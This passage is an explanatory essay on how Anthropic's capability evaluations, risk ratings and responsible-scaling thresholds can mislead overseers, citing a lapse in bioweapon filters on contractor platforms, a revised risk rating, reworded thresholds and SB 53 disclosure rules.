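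The measures that replace saturated tests don't always agree. Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model, scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, a gain Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz thinks the second result suggests a larger advance. The index covers many skills, so it could easily understate progress in a model built for internal research.

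Trends are no easier to interpret. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, another summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that capabilities were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the calculation. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but it was less confident than for any earlier model and acknowledged relying more on subjective judgement. An overseer needs to know this because a "not crossed" judgement is less reliable when it depends on an explanation of a trend than when the model has failed a clear test.

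A rating can also be wrong because of something the developer never tested. The Next Web reported that for eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chatted with its models to provide training feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used another model to search the conversations. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

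Anthropic nevertheless changed its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", partly because the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. This was reasonable, and it suggests that the original rating should have allowed more for such mistakes. When the estimated risk from known causes is very small, most of the total risk can come from causes the company has overlooked.

Companies also revise the thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in August that its models did not meet the new threshold but might give such people significant help, so they might well have met the old one.

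Revising a threshold can be justified, since the old wording may have covered help that adds little danger. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but argues that they should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on obvious dangers that the wording doesn't cover.

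SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then see that the framework changed, but if its thresholds are in words, they can't tell how much more risk the company has decided to accept. They could tell if the company had defined "significantly help" as doubling an attacker's chance of success and "functionally substitute" as multiplying it by ten.
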